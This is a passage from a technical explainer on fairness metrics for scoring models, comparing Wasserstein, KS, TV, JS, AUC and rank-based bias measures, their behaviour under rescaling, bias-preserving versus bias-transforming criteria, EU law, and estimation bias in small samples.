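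A small KS does not guarantee a small W1 when scores are unbounded. Pagès and Panloup derive a guarantee by also limiting the scores' moments. For example, if the average squared score is finite in both groups, W1 is at most a multiple of the square root of KS, and the multiple depends on how large those averages are. For scores from 0 to 1, W1 is never more than KS, because W1 is the area between the CDFs, and that area is at most KS high and 1 wide.

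KS resists extreme values, but it can also miss important differences between groups in the tails. *VERaiPHY* (2026), which covers the validation of AI models in physics, describes KS as most sensitive near the centre of the distributions rather than in the tails. In the tails, both CDFs are close to 0 or close to 1, so the gap between them can only be small. Suppose an employer promotes people with a score above 0.9, and 2% of one group and 0.5% of another qualify. Members of the first group are four times as likely to be promoted, but the gap is only 1.5 percentage points, and a slightly larger gap in the middle of the scale would determine KS instead.

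W1's sensitivity to extreme values is a fault only when the values are errors. Markatou and colleagues distinguish outliers, which look inconsistent with the rest of the data, from influential observations, which have a large effect on the result. A mistaken income of $5 million is an outlier under any measure, but it has much more influence on W1 than on KS. If a company really pays 1% of its men $5 million and no women close to that, those salaries are part of the disparity and a pay review should count them.

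An analyst who suspects errors can cap the scores before calculating W1. With incomes from $0 to a cap of $200,000, errors in 1% of one group can change W1 by at most $2,000. The cap also hides any real difference above $200,000, so it is more suitable for a lender that treats all such incomes alike than for a pay review. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the original scores and report how much of W1 comes from the top 1% of ranks. In the example of the multiplied incomes, nearly all of the $49,500 would come from there, so the analyst would know which records to check.

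## Whether the measure should change when scores are rescaled

Miroshnikov and colleagues want a bias measure to change under every monotone rescaling of the scores (one that keeps everyone's rank) except a shift, while Han and colleagues want it to change under none. The choice matters because a rescaling can reverse which of two models looks more biased.

### A change of scale that reverses the verdict

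Suppose two models estimate the chance that an applicant will repay. Model 1 gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.50 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.60. Model 2 gives the two groups 0.95 and 0.98, respectively. Many models can also report each estimate as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as probabilities | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
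| W1 in probabilities | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Scores as log-odds | 0 and 0.41 | 2.94 and 3.89 |
| W1 in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| KS and TV | 1 | 1 |
| JS | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Model 1 has more than three times the bias of model 2 when measured in probabilities, but less than half when measured in log-odds, and both calculations are correct. Model 1 predicts 50 defaults per 100 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2, a difference of 10. Model 2 predicts 5 and 2, a difference of 3, but the predicted risk for group 1 is two and a half times as high. Log-odds stretch the two ends of the probability scale, where a small difference in probability can be a large proportional difference in risk. KS, TV and JS have the same values on both scales, but they also have the same values for both models.

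Rescaling can even change which group has the higher mean. If everyone in one group earns $50,000, while half of another group earn $20,000 and half earn $90,000, the second group's mean is $5,000 higher. Some salary models predict the logarithm of income instead, and on that scale the first group has the higher mean. This can happen only when each group is ahead at some ranks, because a monotone rescaling can change the size of the gap at each rank but not its direction.

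### Why the measure might need to change

Miroshnikov and colleagues start from quantities such as income, where the values themselves matter to people, so they expect the measure to change if all incomes double. They object that KS depends only on the share of each group at or below each score, not on how far apart the scores are.

Their theorem states that a continuous, strictly increasing transformation T changes the Wasserstein distance. To prove it, they put everyone in one group at a and everyone in the other at b, with a < b. W1 is b − a before the transformation and T(b) − T(a) afterwards. If T left W1 unchanged for every such pair, then

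T(b) − T(a) = b − a, for all a < b

The equation implies only that T is a shift, meaning that it adds the same constant to every score. The 2021 version of the paper concludes that T must be the identity, which leaves every score unchanged, and so excludes only the identity from the theorem. But T(x) = x + 5 also satisfies the equation, and adding 5 to everyone's score never changes W1. The later version of the theorem excludes all shifts.

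### Why it might need to stay the same

Han and colleagues want to compare models by their bias values alone, whatever scale each model uses. W1 can fail this test, as it does for the two models above.

Becker and colleagues give a more practical argument. A logistic regression first calculates a weighted sum of an applicant's characteristics, which is the log-odds, and then converts it to a probability. A lender could use either as the score. Whichever it chose, it would set its cut-off on the same scale and accept the same applicants. Becker and colleagues conclude that the two versions are equally fair and should have the same bias.

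They also warn that a firm could hide bias by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups differ little and shrinking the parts where they differ a lot. Suppose two groups have identical scores, except that 30% of group 1 score 0.6 where the matching 30% of group 2 score 0.4. W1 is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and KS is 0.3. If the firm squeezes the range from 0.4 to 0.6 into 0.49 to 0.51 and stretches the rest of the scale to fill the space, W1 falls to 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, while KS stays at 0.3. Nobody's rank has changed, so a lender that moves its cut-off to match will make the same decisions as before.

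This trick is easier to catch when scores are supposed to be probabilities. If 40% of the people who scored 0.4 repay, 40% will still repay after the firm changes their score to 0.49, so comparing predictions with outcomes would expose the error. A credit score in points doesn't stand for a fixed probability, so an auditor would have less to check it against.

The arguments for and against invariance concern different kinds of change. Doubling incomes gives people more money, but a lender that switches from probabilities to log-odds and converts its cut-off to match still makes the same decisions. The scores alone don't show which kind of change has taken place, so no formula that uses only the scores can be right in both cases, and an analyst also has to know how the scores affect people.

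### Why KS, AUC, TV and JS do not change

The proof for KS, which Miroshnikov and colleagues also give, is a change of variables. Let T be continuous and strictly increasing. A person scores at or below t before the rescaling exactly when that person scores at or below T(t) afterwards. If F_T and G_T are the groups' CDFs after the rescaling, then

F_T(T(t)) = F(t) and G_T(T(t)) = G(t)

Every threshold gap is therefore the same size at the converted cut-off. Any new cut-off that doesn't correspond to an old one is below everyone's score or above everyone's score, so the gap there is 0. The largest gap, which is KS, therefore doesn't change.

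The AUC between groups depends only on who scores higher in each pair of people, or whether they tie. An increasing transformation of the scores changes neither, so the AUC stays the same.

TV and JS stay the same under any invertible transformation T, including one that changes people's order. TV is the largest difference between the groups' shares over all sets of scores. Each set of old scores corresponds to a set of new scores that contains the same people, so this largest difference doesn't change. For JS, T moves both groups' shares at x to T(x). The ratio of each share to the mixture stays the same, and so does every term in the sum.

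When scores have densities and T is smooth and increasing, with slope T′, the transformation divides both densities by T′(x) and multiplies the width of each small interval by T′(x). The two factors cancel:

∫ |p_T(y) − q_T(y)| dy = ∫ [|p(x) − q(x)| / T′(x)] × T′(x) dx = ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The logarithms in JS contain only ratios of densities, so the same cancellation works there.

Because of this strong form of invariance, TV and JS ignore how far apart scores are. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into five bands, numbered from worst to best, and group 1 has 20% of its members in each. In one case, group 2 differs only in that 10% of its members are in band 4 instead of band 3. In the other, the 10% are in band 5 instead of band 1. TV and JS are the same in both cases, even though those members are one band higher in the first and four bands higher in the second.

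| | Band 4 instead of 3 | Band 5 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| JS | 0.02 bits | 0.02 bits |
| KS | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AUC, distance from 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| W1, in bands | 0.1 | 0.4 |

TV and JS are the same in both cases, although moving from the worst band to the best could turn a refusal into the lender's cheapest loan. KS is also the same, because the largest gap at any cut-off is 10 percentage points in both cases. But in the second case the gap is 10 points at all four cut-offs between bands, which raises the AUC. A measure can therefore be invariant under monotone rescaling and still depend on how far apart people are in the ranking.

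A measure that meets Han and colleagues' formal definition of fidelity can depend on the pairs of shares, such as 20% against 10%, but not on which scores those shares belong to. This rules out AUC, KS and W1.

Even the weaker form of invariance rules out continuity for any bias measure that is zero exactly when the two groups' score distributions coincide. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.5 and everyone in group 2 scores slightly more. A monotone rescaling can change this gap to any other size, so an invariant measure must have the same value whether the gap is 0.4 or a billionth. That value is above zero because the distributions differ, so the measure jumps to zero when the gap closes. This is why neither ABPC nor ABCC could be both invariant and continuous.

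### Averaging over the scores people receive

Becker and colleagues propose an invariant measure that keeps much of the structure of W1. For scores from 0 to 1, W1 is the average threshold gap when every cut-off counts equally. They instead weight each cut-off by how many people have that score. Let H be the CDF of everybody's scores, both groups together, and h the density. Their standardized measure, which can also be called the rank-based bias, is

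rank-based bias = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| h(t) dt

It is the expected threshold gap when an analyst picks a person at random and uses that person's score as the cut-off.

They prove that this equals W1 after every score has become a rank, where a person's rank is the share of everybody who scores at or below that person. To see why, substitute r = H(t):

rank-based bias = ∫ |F(H⁻¹(r)) − G(H⁻¹(r))| dr, for r from 0 to 1

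F(H⁻¹(r)) is the share of group 1 whose rank is at or below r, so it is the CDF of group 1's ranks. The integral is the area between two CDFs, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1). The ranks don't depend on the scale of the scores, so the distance doesn't either.

In the worked example, the eight scores alternate between groups B and A, starting with B's lowest. B's ranks are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and A's are 2/8, 4/8, 6/8 and 8/8. The rank-based bias is 1/8. It would still be 1/8 if each member of B scored only a billionth less than the corresponding member of A.

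The rank-based bias is related to the AUC in the same way that W1 is related to the mean difference. Let w be group 1's share of all the people, and let AUC be the chance that a member of group 1 outscores a member of group 2. For continuous scores, comparisons within a group average ½, so

average rank of group 1 = w × ½ + (1 − w) × AUC

average rank of group 2 = (1 − w) × ½ + w × (1 − AUC)

Subtracting gives a difference in average ranks of AUC − ½, which is the rank version of the mean difference in scores. The rank-based bias equals the distance of the AUC from ½ when one group is ahead at every cut-off, and exceeds it when gaps in opposite directions cancel. Between A and C, the AUC is exactly 0.5, so its distance from ½ is misleadingly zero, but the rank-based bias is 0.125.

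By the same formula, the rank-based bias is 0.5 when everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other, because the AUC is then 1. This is the maximum when the scores are continuous and the comparison includes everybody. Comparisons among people with the same outcome have a higher limit, which Becker and colleagues prove is 1 minus half the share of people with that outcome. If a tenth of borrowers default, the limit is 0.95 among defaulters and 0.55 among the rest, so a bias of 0.5 is close to the maximum for non-defaulters but not for defaulters.

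Franks and Miroshnikov show that the average threshold gap generally differs from W1 on ranks when a positive share of people have the same score. They restore the equality by defining a person's rank as the share of people who score strictly below that person, rather than at or below. Suppose 80% of applicants are in group 1 and all score 0.5, while the rest are in group 2 and all score 0.6. If a lender accepts people above its cut-off, the gap is 1 at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0 at a cut-off of 0.6. Since 80% of people score 0.5, the average gap is 0.8. Under the original definition, the two groups' ranks are 0.8 and 1, so W1 is 0.2. Under the revised definition, they are 0 and 0.8, so W1 is 0.8.

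If the lender also accepted people exactly at its cut-off, the average gap would be 0.2. This choice usually matters little, but it matters here because every cut-off in the calculation is somebody's score. An analyst with coarse scores, such as deciles, should therefore state whether people exactly at the cut-off are accepted.

### Results on court, credit and census data

Becker and colleagues tested the measure on three public datasets. They focused on equalized odds, which compares people with the same outcome, and reported the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates separately. They still weighted the cut-offs by everyone's scores. To check whether a bias could be due to chance, they used permutation tests, which randomly reassign the group labels many times and count how often the resulting bias is at least as large as the one observed.

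The first dataset covers 7,214 people with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The decile scores were reversed so that a high score was favourable. Between Black and white defendants, the average gap was 16.1 percentage points in true-positive rates and 15.4 points in false-positive rates. Both gaps were entirely to the disadvantage of Black defendants, with p-values below 0.01. Black defendants were therefore less likely than white defendants to pass a cut-off, whether or not they reoffended. Weighting all cut-offs equally made little difference here.

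On the German Credit data, which covers 1,000 borrowers, they trained one logistic regression with sex among its nine inputs and another without it. Removing sex reduced the average gap in true-positive rates from 8.3 points to 4.8 and the gap in false-positive rates from 9.2 to 2.5. The first model's gaps were almost entirely against women. They write that the second model mostly favours women, but the p-values for its two gaps were 0.32 and 0.99, so chance could easily explain both.

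The two ways of weighting cut-offs differed most clearly on the Adult census data, which covers 32,561 people. The models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. XGBoost combines many decision trees. In the table, "equal weights" means W1 divided by the length of the score range.

| Average gap between women and men | Logistic regression | Logistic regression without sex | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
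| True-positive rate, rank-based | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| False-positive rate, rank-based | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| True-positive rate, equal weights | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| False-positive rate, equal weights | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.101 |

For the first logistic regression, the gap in true-positive rates is larger than the gap in false-positive rates with equal weights, but smaller with rank-based weights. Most people in this dataset have low scores, so the rank-based version gives more weight to low cut-offs. A developer who wanted to reduce the larger gap first would therefore choose a different gap depending on the weights. For each type of gap, however, the order of the three models is the same under both versions.

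The experiments also show that a measure can be unaffected by too many changes. Some researchers compare the groups' ROC curves, which plot each group's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. Rescaling only one group's scores doesn't change either curve. A model could subtract 0.2 from every woman's score without affecting this comparison, even though fewer women would pass a given cut-off. On Adult, the average gap between the ROC curves for the first logistic regression was 0.050, and 98% of it was in women's favour, because the model was better at telling high earners from low earners among women than among men. Yet at every cut-off applied to both groups, women had lower true-positive and false-positive rates, so a woman was less likely to pass than a man with the same outcome.

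In a simulation, Becker and colleagues moved the two groups' scores further apart among people with the favourable outcome, but the ROC comparison did not detect the growing difference. As the scores for favourable and unfavourable outcomes separate, both groups' ROC curves approach the best possible curve and therefore each other.

### One formula for both kinds

Franks and Miroshnikov, who accept that an invariant measure may be preferable when the ranking is what matters, include both kinds in their family of measures:

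bias = ∫ c(F(t), G(t)) μ(dt)

The function c assigns a cost to the difference between the groups at cut-off t, and μ says how much weight each cut-off gets, with the weights adding up to 1. For scores from 0 to 1:

| Weights μ | Cost c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All on one cut-off | size of the gap | threshold gap |
| Equal from 0 to 1 | size of the gap | W1 |
| In proportion to everybody's scores | size of the gap | rank-based bias |
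| In proportion to the cut-offs lenders use | size of the gap | expected threshold gap |
| Equal from 0 to 1 | square of the gap | half the energy distance |

The measure can also be a weighted average, over cut-offs t, of the absolute difference between the logarithms of F(t) and G(t). If lenders accept people with a low predicted risk, F(t) and G(t) are the two groups' acceptance rates, and this difference is the absolute value of the logarithm of their ratio. It is infinite at any cut-off where a lender would accept nobody from one group and somebody from the other, so those cut-offs must have zero weight.

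On this view, the dispute over rescaling is about how to weight the gaps. A monotone rescaling leaves the measure unchanged if the weights move with the scores, as they do when each gap is weighted by the number of people at that score. But if an analyst weights all parts of the model's scale equally, rescaling changes the weights and can therefore change the measure.

This explains the reversal between the two models at the start. In probabilities, W1 gives equal weight to all cut-offs from 0 to 1, so 10% of the weight falls between model 1's two groups (0.50 and 0.60) and 3% between model 2's (0.95 and 0.98). In log-odds, it gives equal weight to equal stretches of log-odds, and the stretch from 0.95 to 0.98 is longer than the one from 0.50 to 0.60. If a lender using model 2 is equally likely to choose any cut-off from 0.9 to 1, the chance that the cut-off separates the groups is 0.03 /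 0.1, or 30%. The chance is still 30% if the lender converts both the scores and its possible cut-offs to log-odds.

Franks and Miroshnikov also show that, under certain conditions, members of this family are transport costs. If many cut-offs are drawn according to the weights, the shares of each group at or below them form two lists. Both shares rise with the cut-off, so matching the lists in order pairs the shares that belong to the same cut-off. The bias is the average cost of these pairs. The result requires, among other things, that the cost be a convex function of the gap and that the CDFs be continuous and strictly increasing over the same range of scores that the weights cover. Discrete scores do not meet these conditions, but the formula for the bias still works for them.

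### Choosing by how the score will affect people

When a score sets a price or an amount of money, the measure should change if the amounts change. It is safest to convert each score to the amount it produces and calculate W1 on those amounts. Suppose a lender charges $50 a year more for each extra percentage point of predicted default risk. The groups' charges then differ by $500 under model 1 and $150 under model 2, so model 1 is worse. Suppose instead that a bank raises an applicant's credit limit by $2,000 for each unit of log-odds. The limits then differ by about $800 under model 1 and $1,900 under model 2, so model 2 is worse. Both comparisons are right for their uses, and they don't depend on the scale on which scores are reported. The rank-based bias is unsuitable here because it would stay the same if every gap in dollars doubled.

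Ranked selection should be judged with an invariant measure, because only the order of the scores matters. Suppose two groups of 500 apply to a college, which admits the 100 highest scorers, 70 from group 1 and 30 from group 2. The acceptance rates are 14% and 6%, a gap of 8 percentage points on any scale. If the number of places could be anything from 50 to 200, the college can average the gap over that range. The full rank-based bias would also include gaps at numbers of places the college will never offer, such as 900.

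When the cut-off is unknown, each possible cut-off should be weighted by the chance that a lender will use it. Franks and Miroshnikov note that analysts typically have some idea of which cut-offs are more likely. The rank-based bias is a reasonable starting point, but it treats every overall acceptance rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A bank that expects to accept between 60% and 80% of applicants can restrict the average to that range. If it has no idea which cut-offs are likely, it can report KS, which also stays the same when scores are rescaled.

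## Whether the measure should accept inequality already in the data

The fifth property in the FairCanary list, that a measure should be bias-transforming, concerns what counts as bias, whereas the criteria so far concern how a measure turns two sets of scores into a number. If past borrowers in one group repaid less often than those in another, a model that predicts repayment well will give the two groups different scores. Researchers disagree about whether a measure should count that difference as bias.

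Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort fairness metrics into two kinds. A metric is bias-preserving if a classifier that predicts every recorded label correctly always satisfies it, and bias-transforming if such a classifier can violate it.

Suppose 60 of 100 past borrowers in group 1 repaid their loans, and 40 of 100 in group 2 did. A perfect classifier accepts exactly the people who repaid. Its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 0% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds, and it would do so at any repayment rates. But it accepts 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, which violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Equalized odds is therefore bias-preserving, and demographic parity is bias-transforming.

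Wachter and colleagues apply the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and count 13 as bias-preserving. Two of the 13 qualify only if a model can predict perfectly without using the protected attribute, such as race or sex. Calibration, which requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups, is one of the other 11.

Wachter and colleagues draw this distinction because bias can enter a model in two ways. They use "technical bias" for errors that the model adds, and "social bias" for inequality already in society and therefore in the data. Bias-preserving metrics can reveal only technical bias. Their main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to grade A-levels in 2020, when the pandemic prevented pupils from sitting the exams. It based grades partly on each school's past results, which capped the marks of strong pupils at schools that had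 done badly before. Poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities lost the most. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks in line with teachers' predictions, but this did not address why some schools had done badly.

### What the labels record

A classifier can predict every label correctly even when the labels reflect unequal treatment. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) discusses an example from Reuben Binns in which women have worse repayment records than men, possibly because lenders gave men more time to pay.

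In the 60-and-40 example, suppose that 60 people in group 2 would also have repaid if the lender had given them the extra time it gave group 1. The lender instead recorded 20 of them as defaulters. A classifier that reproduces the labels has no gap in true-positive rates when measured against those labels. But among people who would have repaid on equal terms, it accepts all 60 in group 1 and only 40 of the 60 in group 2, a gap of 33 percentage points.

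The other explanation Binns considers is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case the labels are accurate, and better record-keeping would not close the gap. The gap in acceptance rates is 20 points under either explanation, so demographic parity can't distinguish between them.

Bias-transforming measures can also miss biased labels, because they take equal treatment of the groups as their baseline, which is not always right. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women deserve promotion, but managers promote 50 of each. A model that perfectly copies these decisions satisfies demographic parity, even though 20 deserving women are not promoted.

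Wachter and colleagues describe two further problems with labels. Developers often train a model on something easier to record than what they want to predict, such as arrests instead of crimes. And a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it could check equalized odds for everyone only by lending to some applicants at random. Comparing all the scores doesn't require outcomes. But Ghosh and colleagues concede that disparities calculated this way only approximate the actual discrimination, and they recommend using QDD alongside measures that need labels.

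### The comparison and the distance are separate choices

Unlike the other criteria, which depend on the measure's formula, the perfect-classifier test depends on whose scores the analyst compares.

A formula in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* covers both kinds of comparison. Divide some or all of the people into sets A₁, …, A_M that don't overlap. For two groups,

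bias = Σ w_m × W1(scores of group 1 within A_m, scores of group 2 within A_m), for m from 1 to M

The weights w_m add up to 1. If all of them are above zero, the choice of sets determines which condition a bias of zero represents:

| Sets | Condition when the bias is 0 | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| One set containing everyone | Demographic parity | Bias-transforming |
| People who repaid; people who defaulted | Equalized odds | Bias-preserving |
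| Only people who repaid | Equal opportunity | Bias-preserving |
| People in each income band | Conditional demographic parity | Bias-transforming |

Every row uses the same distance, W1. The software described in fair-scoring's *Concepts* also uses a single Wasserstein function, and a setting lets the user choose whether to compare everyone, only people with the favourable outcome, or only people with the unfavourable one. Replacing W1 with KS or JS would not change the last column, because those distances are also zero exactly when the distributions coincide.

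Ghosh and colleagues therefore go too far when they list "bias-transforming" among the properties of QDD itself. They also define a conditional version of QDD, which compares people who share certain attributes. If the shared attribute is the true outcome, this version is bias-preserving.

Conditional demographic parity is bias-transforming because a perfect classifier need not satisfy it, but it can still hide a large gap. Suppose that 75% of people with high incomes repay and 25% of people with low incomes do, whichever group they belong to. In group 1, 70% of people have high incomes, and in group 2 only 30% do. The overall repayment rates are then

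group 1: 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%

group 2: 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40%

A perfect classifier accepts 20 percentage points more of group 1 than of group 2. Within each income band, however, it accepts the same share of both groups, so the conditional W1 is 0. An analyst who conditions on income treats the whole gap as acceptable, which is a large assumption if group 2's lower incomes are the result of discrimination.

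Equalized odds works in the same way, with the recorded label in place of income. Wachter and colleagues object that people who use it often don't notice they have made such a choice. Conditional demographic parity at least requires the analyst to name the variable, though they acknowledge that a developer could pick a favourable one. They recommend publishing the choice with summary statistics so that others can challenge it.

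### The argument from EU law

Wachter and colleagues prefer bias-transforming metrics because of the purpose of EU non-discrimination law. The ban on direct discrimination reflects formal equality, which means treating like cases alike. Substantive equality also takes into account that some groups start from a worse position. Many legal scholars regard substantive equality as the law's aim, and Wachter and colleagues read the European Court of Justice as agreeing.

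The ban on indirect discrimination serves this aim. It covers rules that look neutral but put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, such as a minimum height for a job, which disadvantages women. Someone who challenges such a rule must show the disadvantage. The burden of proof then moves to the organisation, which can defend the rule by showing that it is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. A fire service might justify physical requirements on safety grounds.

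Wachter and colleagues argue that an accurate model that only has to satisfy a bias-preserving metric will often repeat the inequality in its training data. A claimant could therefore make an initial case by showing that the inequality existed, without analysing the model in detail. The organisation would then have to justify its choice of metric, and it could not call that choice necessary if a less harmful alternative was available. Wachter and colleagues think bias-transforming metrics provide such an alternative, because they let the organisation decide which differences between groups to accept.

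This last step is the weakest. A metric harms nobody until someone uses it to build or approve a model, so the claimant would be complaining about the model's decisions. Switching metrics would change those decisions only if the organisation then changed the model. The argument is also a prediction about a hypothetical court case. Wachter and colleagues say that bias-preserving metrics are legal in the EU but carry avoidable legal risk, and that courts don't expect decisions to satisfy demographic parity exactly. Judges also consider the size of the disparity, how many people it affects and how badly it could harm them.

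Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, are more critical of parity. They argue that UK law, which they describe as broadly the same as EU law, often accepts true differences between people as a legitimate basis for decisions. They say research on fairness metrics tends to ignore this and treat any unequal outcome as discrimination. But accuracy is not always a defence. Until 2012, European insurers could use sex to set premiums if actuarial data supported it. The European Court of Justice ended the practice, even though the data showed real differences in risk.

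Wachter and colleagues' practical advice depends on the use:

- For diagnosis alone, with no decisions about individuals, either kind of metric is suitable, and they recommend testing with both.
- For decisions in an area with unacceptable historical inequality, they recommend a bias-transforming metric if the law aims at substantive equality. If it aims only at formal equality, either kind will do.
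- For decisions in other areas, either kind is acceptable, but only after the user has shown that no such inequality exists or that a court has already found it justified.

"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" advises users to assume that inequality exists until someone shows otherwise. It accepts bias-preserving metrics as sufficient when the true label is known exactly, as with a biopsy result.

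In 2026, neither US nor EU law prescribes a metric, but both give reasons to start by comparing all applicants. Under the EU and UK approach, a court considers disadvantage first and then justification. An organisation can follow the same order by calculating W1 for everyone, then among people who share the outcome or qualification it would cite as justification. In the United States, the credit regulation no longer covers disparate impact, but courts still read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering it, so a lender that stopped comparing all its applicants could miss a disparity that leads to a lawsuit. The lender may measure how far it is from demographic parity, but it may not close the gap by setting a different cut-off for each group.

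### When the labels are reliable

The opposing view is that demographic parity penalises accurate predictions. The fair-scoring documentation advises against using it where a reliable outcome is available, because even a perfect predictor fails it when the groups have different rates of the outcome. Becker and colleagues also call it unintuitive as a fairness measure in most cases, and prefer comparisons that allow for group differences in the true outcome.

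A short calculation shows how strong this objection is. Let b₁ and b₂ be the shares of the two groups who repay, and suppose that a score satisfies equalized odds. Good borrowers then have the same score distribution in both groups, with CDF R, and bad borrowers have the same distribution in both groups, with CDF D. The CDFs for the whole groups are

F(t) = b₁ R(t) + (1 − b₁) D(t)

G(t) = b₂ R(t) + (1 − b₂) D(t)

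Subtracting one from the other and adding up the gaps over all cut-offs gives

W1 for everyone = |b₁ − b₂| × W1 between good and bad borrowers

The second factor measures how well the score separates people who will repay from people who won't. For a score that satisfies equalized odds, better separation therefore means more measured bias. The measured bias is 0 only if the groups repay at the same rate or the score doesn't predict repayment.

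Forcing a model to satisfy demographic parity leads to more errors. In the 60-and-40 example, a lender that accepts k people from each group makes at least |60 − k| + |k − 40| mistakes. The smallest possible total is 20 among the 200 applicants, for any k from 40 to 60. At k = 40, all 20 mistakes are refusals of good borrowers in group 1, while at k = 60 they are all loans to people in group 2 who will default.

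Equalized odds can penalise accuracy too, because no real lender has a perfect classifier. At best, a lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. Suppose that this chance is 80% for two thirds of group 1 and one third of group 2, and 20% for everybody else. The groups' repayment rates are again 60% and 40%. A model that reports these chances exactly makes no error that better use of its information could avoid, yet it violates both conditions:

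| Model | W1, everyone | W1, people who repaid | W1, people who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier (scores of 0 and 1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 50 people from each group | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Reports the exact chances | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The second model accepts all 40 good borrowers and ten bad ones in group 2, but only 50 of the 60 good borrowers in group 1. The third model has a gap among people who repaid because 89% of them in group 1 had a score of 0.8, compared with 67% in group 2. Predicting each person's exact chance of repaying always satisfies calibration but can violate the other two conditions. Someone who rejects demographic parity because it penalises good predictions therefore has a similar reason to reject equalized odds.

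Hertweck and colleagues use two invented cases to reject a plausible rule for when demographic parity is morally justified. Under this rule, which extends earlier work by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, decisions should satisfy demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and the later differences come from measurement error or injustice.

In one example, discrimination has forced many mothers from one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies develop a severe disorder. A prenatal therapy cures it but causes regular migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows who needs it. If 30 of every 1,000 babies in that group and 10 of every 1,000 in the other have the disorder, demographic parity might mean treating 20 of every 1,000 in each group. Ten sick babies in the first group would then go without the cure, and ten healthy babies in the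 second would get migraines for no benefit. Following the test is best for every individual, so nobody has grounds to object to it, even though the difference between the groups is unjust.

In the other case, drones rescue people from a flood. Sending most of them to the crowded city centre saves the most lives, but leaves members of a group that lives mainly in the suburbs with perhaps a tenth of the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the system should move towards equal chances, even if no injustice led people to live where they do. They admit that this case is weaker than the first and that the number of lives saved should also count.

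Together the cases suggest that whether to remove a gap depends on what the decision does to people as well as on where the gap came from. The therapy case depends on nobody wanting an inaccurate decision. This is seldom true of job interviews, where a candidate who would not have got the job loses little by being interviewed. Loans are somewhere in between. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that blindly enforcing demographic parity could lead banks to lend to people who can't repay, and so cause more bankruptcies in the groups it was supposed to help.

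The objection about accuracy assumes that the labels are reliable, and many of those that lenders and employers use are not. An employer's model may mark people down for career breaks, which are more common among women and may have little to do with how well someone works. Giving career breaks less weight could narrow the gap between men and women and improve predictions of actual performance, even if the model matched past promotions less closely.

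The other reply is that the objection applies to demographic parity as a target, and much less to a measure of a model's distance from it. Becker and colleagues use the term "disparity measure" because even a large difference between groups may have a justification. A lender can find a W1 of 0.2 across everyone without committing to equal acceptance rates. If W1 is also 0 among people with the same recorded outcome, as it is for the perfect classifier, the lender knows that the whole gap comes from differences in the recorded outcomes. The lender should then check how it recorded those outcomes, starting with whether both groups had the same time to pay.

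## What happens with real samples and software

A model can treat two groups identically and still have a W1 above 0 in every audit, because an audit covers a sample of people and two samples from the same distribution almost never match. W1, KS, TV and JS are never negative, so chance differences in opposite directions can't cancel out, and the estimates are too high on average.

### How large the excess is

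Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, so the true W1 and KS are 0. An auditor samples n people from one group and m from the other. At a cut-off t, the gap between the two samples' CDFs is roughly normal, with mean 0 and variance t(1 − t)(1/n + 1/m). The average size of such a variable, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 standard deviations. Adding this up over all cut-offs gives

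average W1 ≈ 0.31 × √(1/n + 1/m)

For the largest gap, the standard theory of the KS test gives

average KS ≈ 0.87 × √(1/n + 1/m)

The table includes small corrections for the smaller samples.

| People in the two samples | Average W1 | Average KS |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.062 | 0.16 |
| 50 and 5,000 | 0.044 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.0063 | 0.017 |

With 50 people in each sample, a model with no bias has an average W1 of 0.062, which is more than the 0.05 between groups A and B in the worked example. Its average KS corresponds to an apparent gap of 16 percentage points at the worst cut-off. Adding thousands of people to one group barely reduces the noise, which comes mainly from the smaller sample. A company that compares several minorities with the majority will therefore tend to find the most bias in its smallest group, even if the model treats them all alike.

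The signed mean difference doesn't have this problem, because its errors cancel on average. If an analyst takes the absolute value, the errors no longer cancel, and the average for two samples of 50 is about 0.046.

The excess in W1 shrinks when the groups really differ. If one group is so far ahead that chance can't reverse the order at any cut-off, W1 equals the mean difference and is correct on average. The estimates are therefore least reliable when the true bias is small.

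### Subtracting the excess

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same problem in six measures that summarise a model's performance across many groups, such as the gap between the best and worst groups. They simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures were too high on average, even when the model was equally accurate for every group, and the excess grew as the groups got smaller.

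For one of the six, the variance of the groups' results, they derive the excess exactly:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

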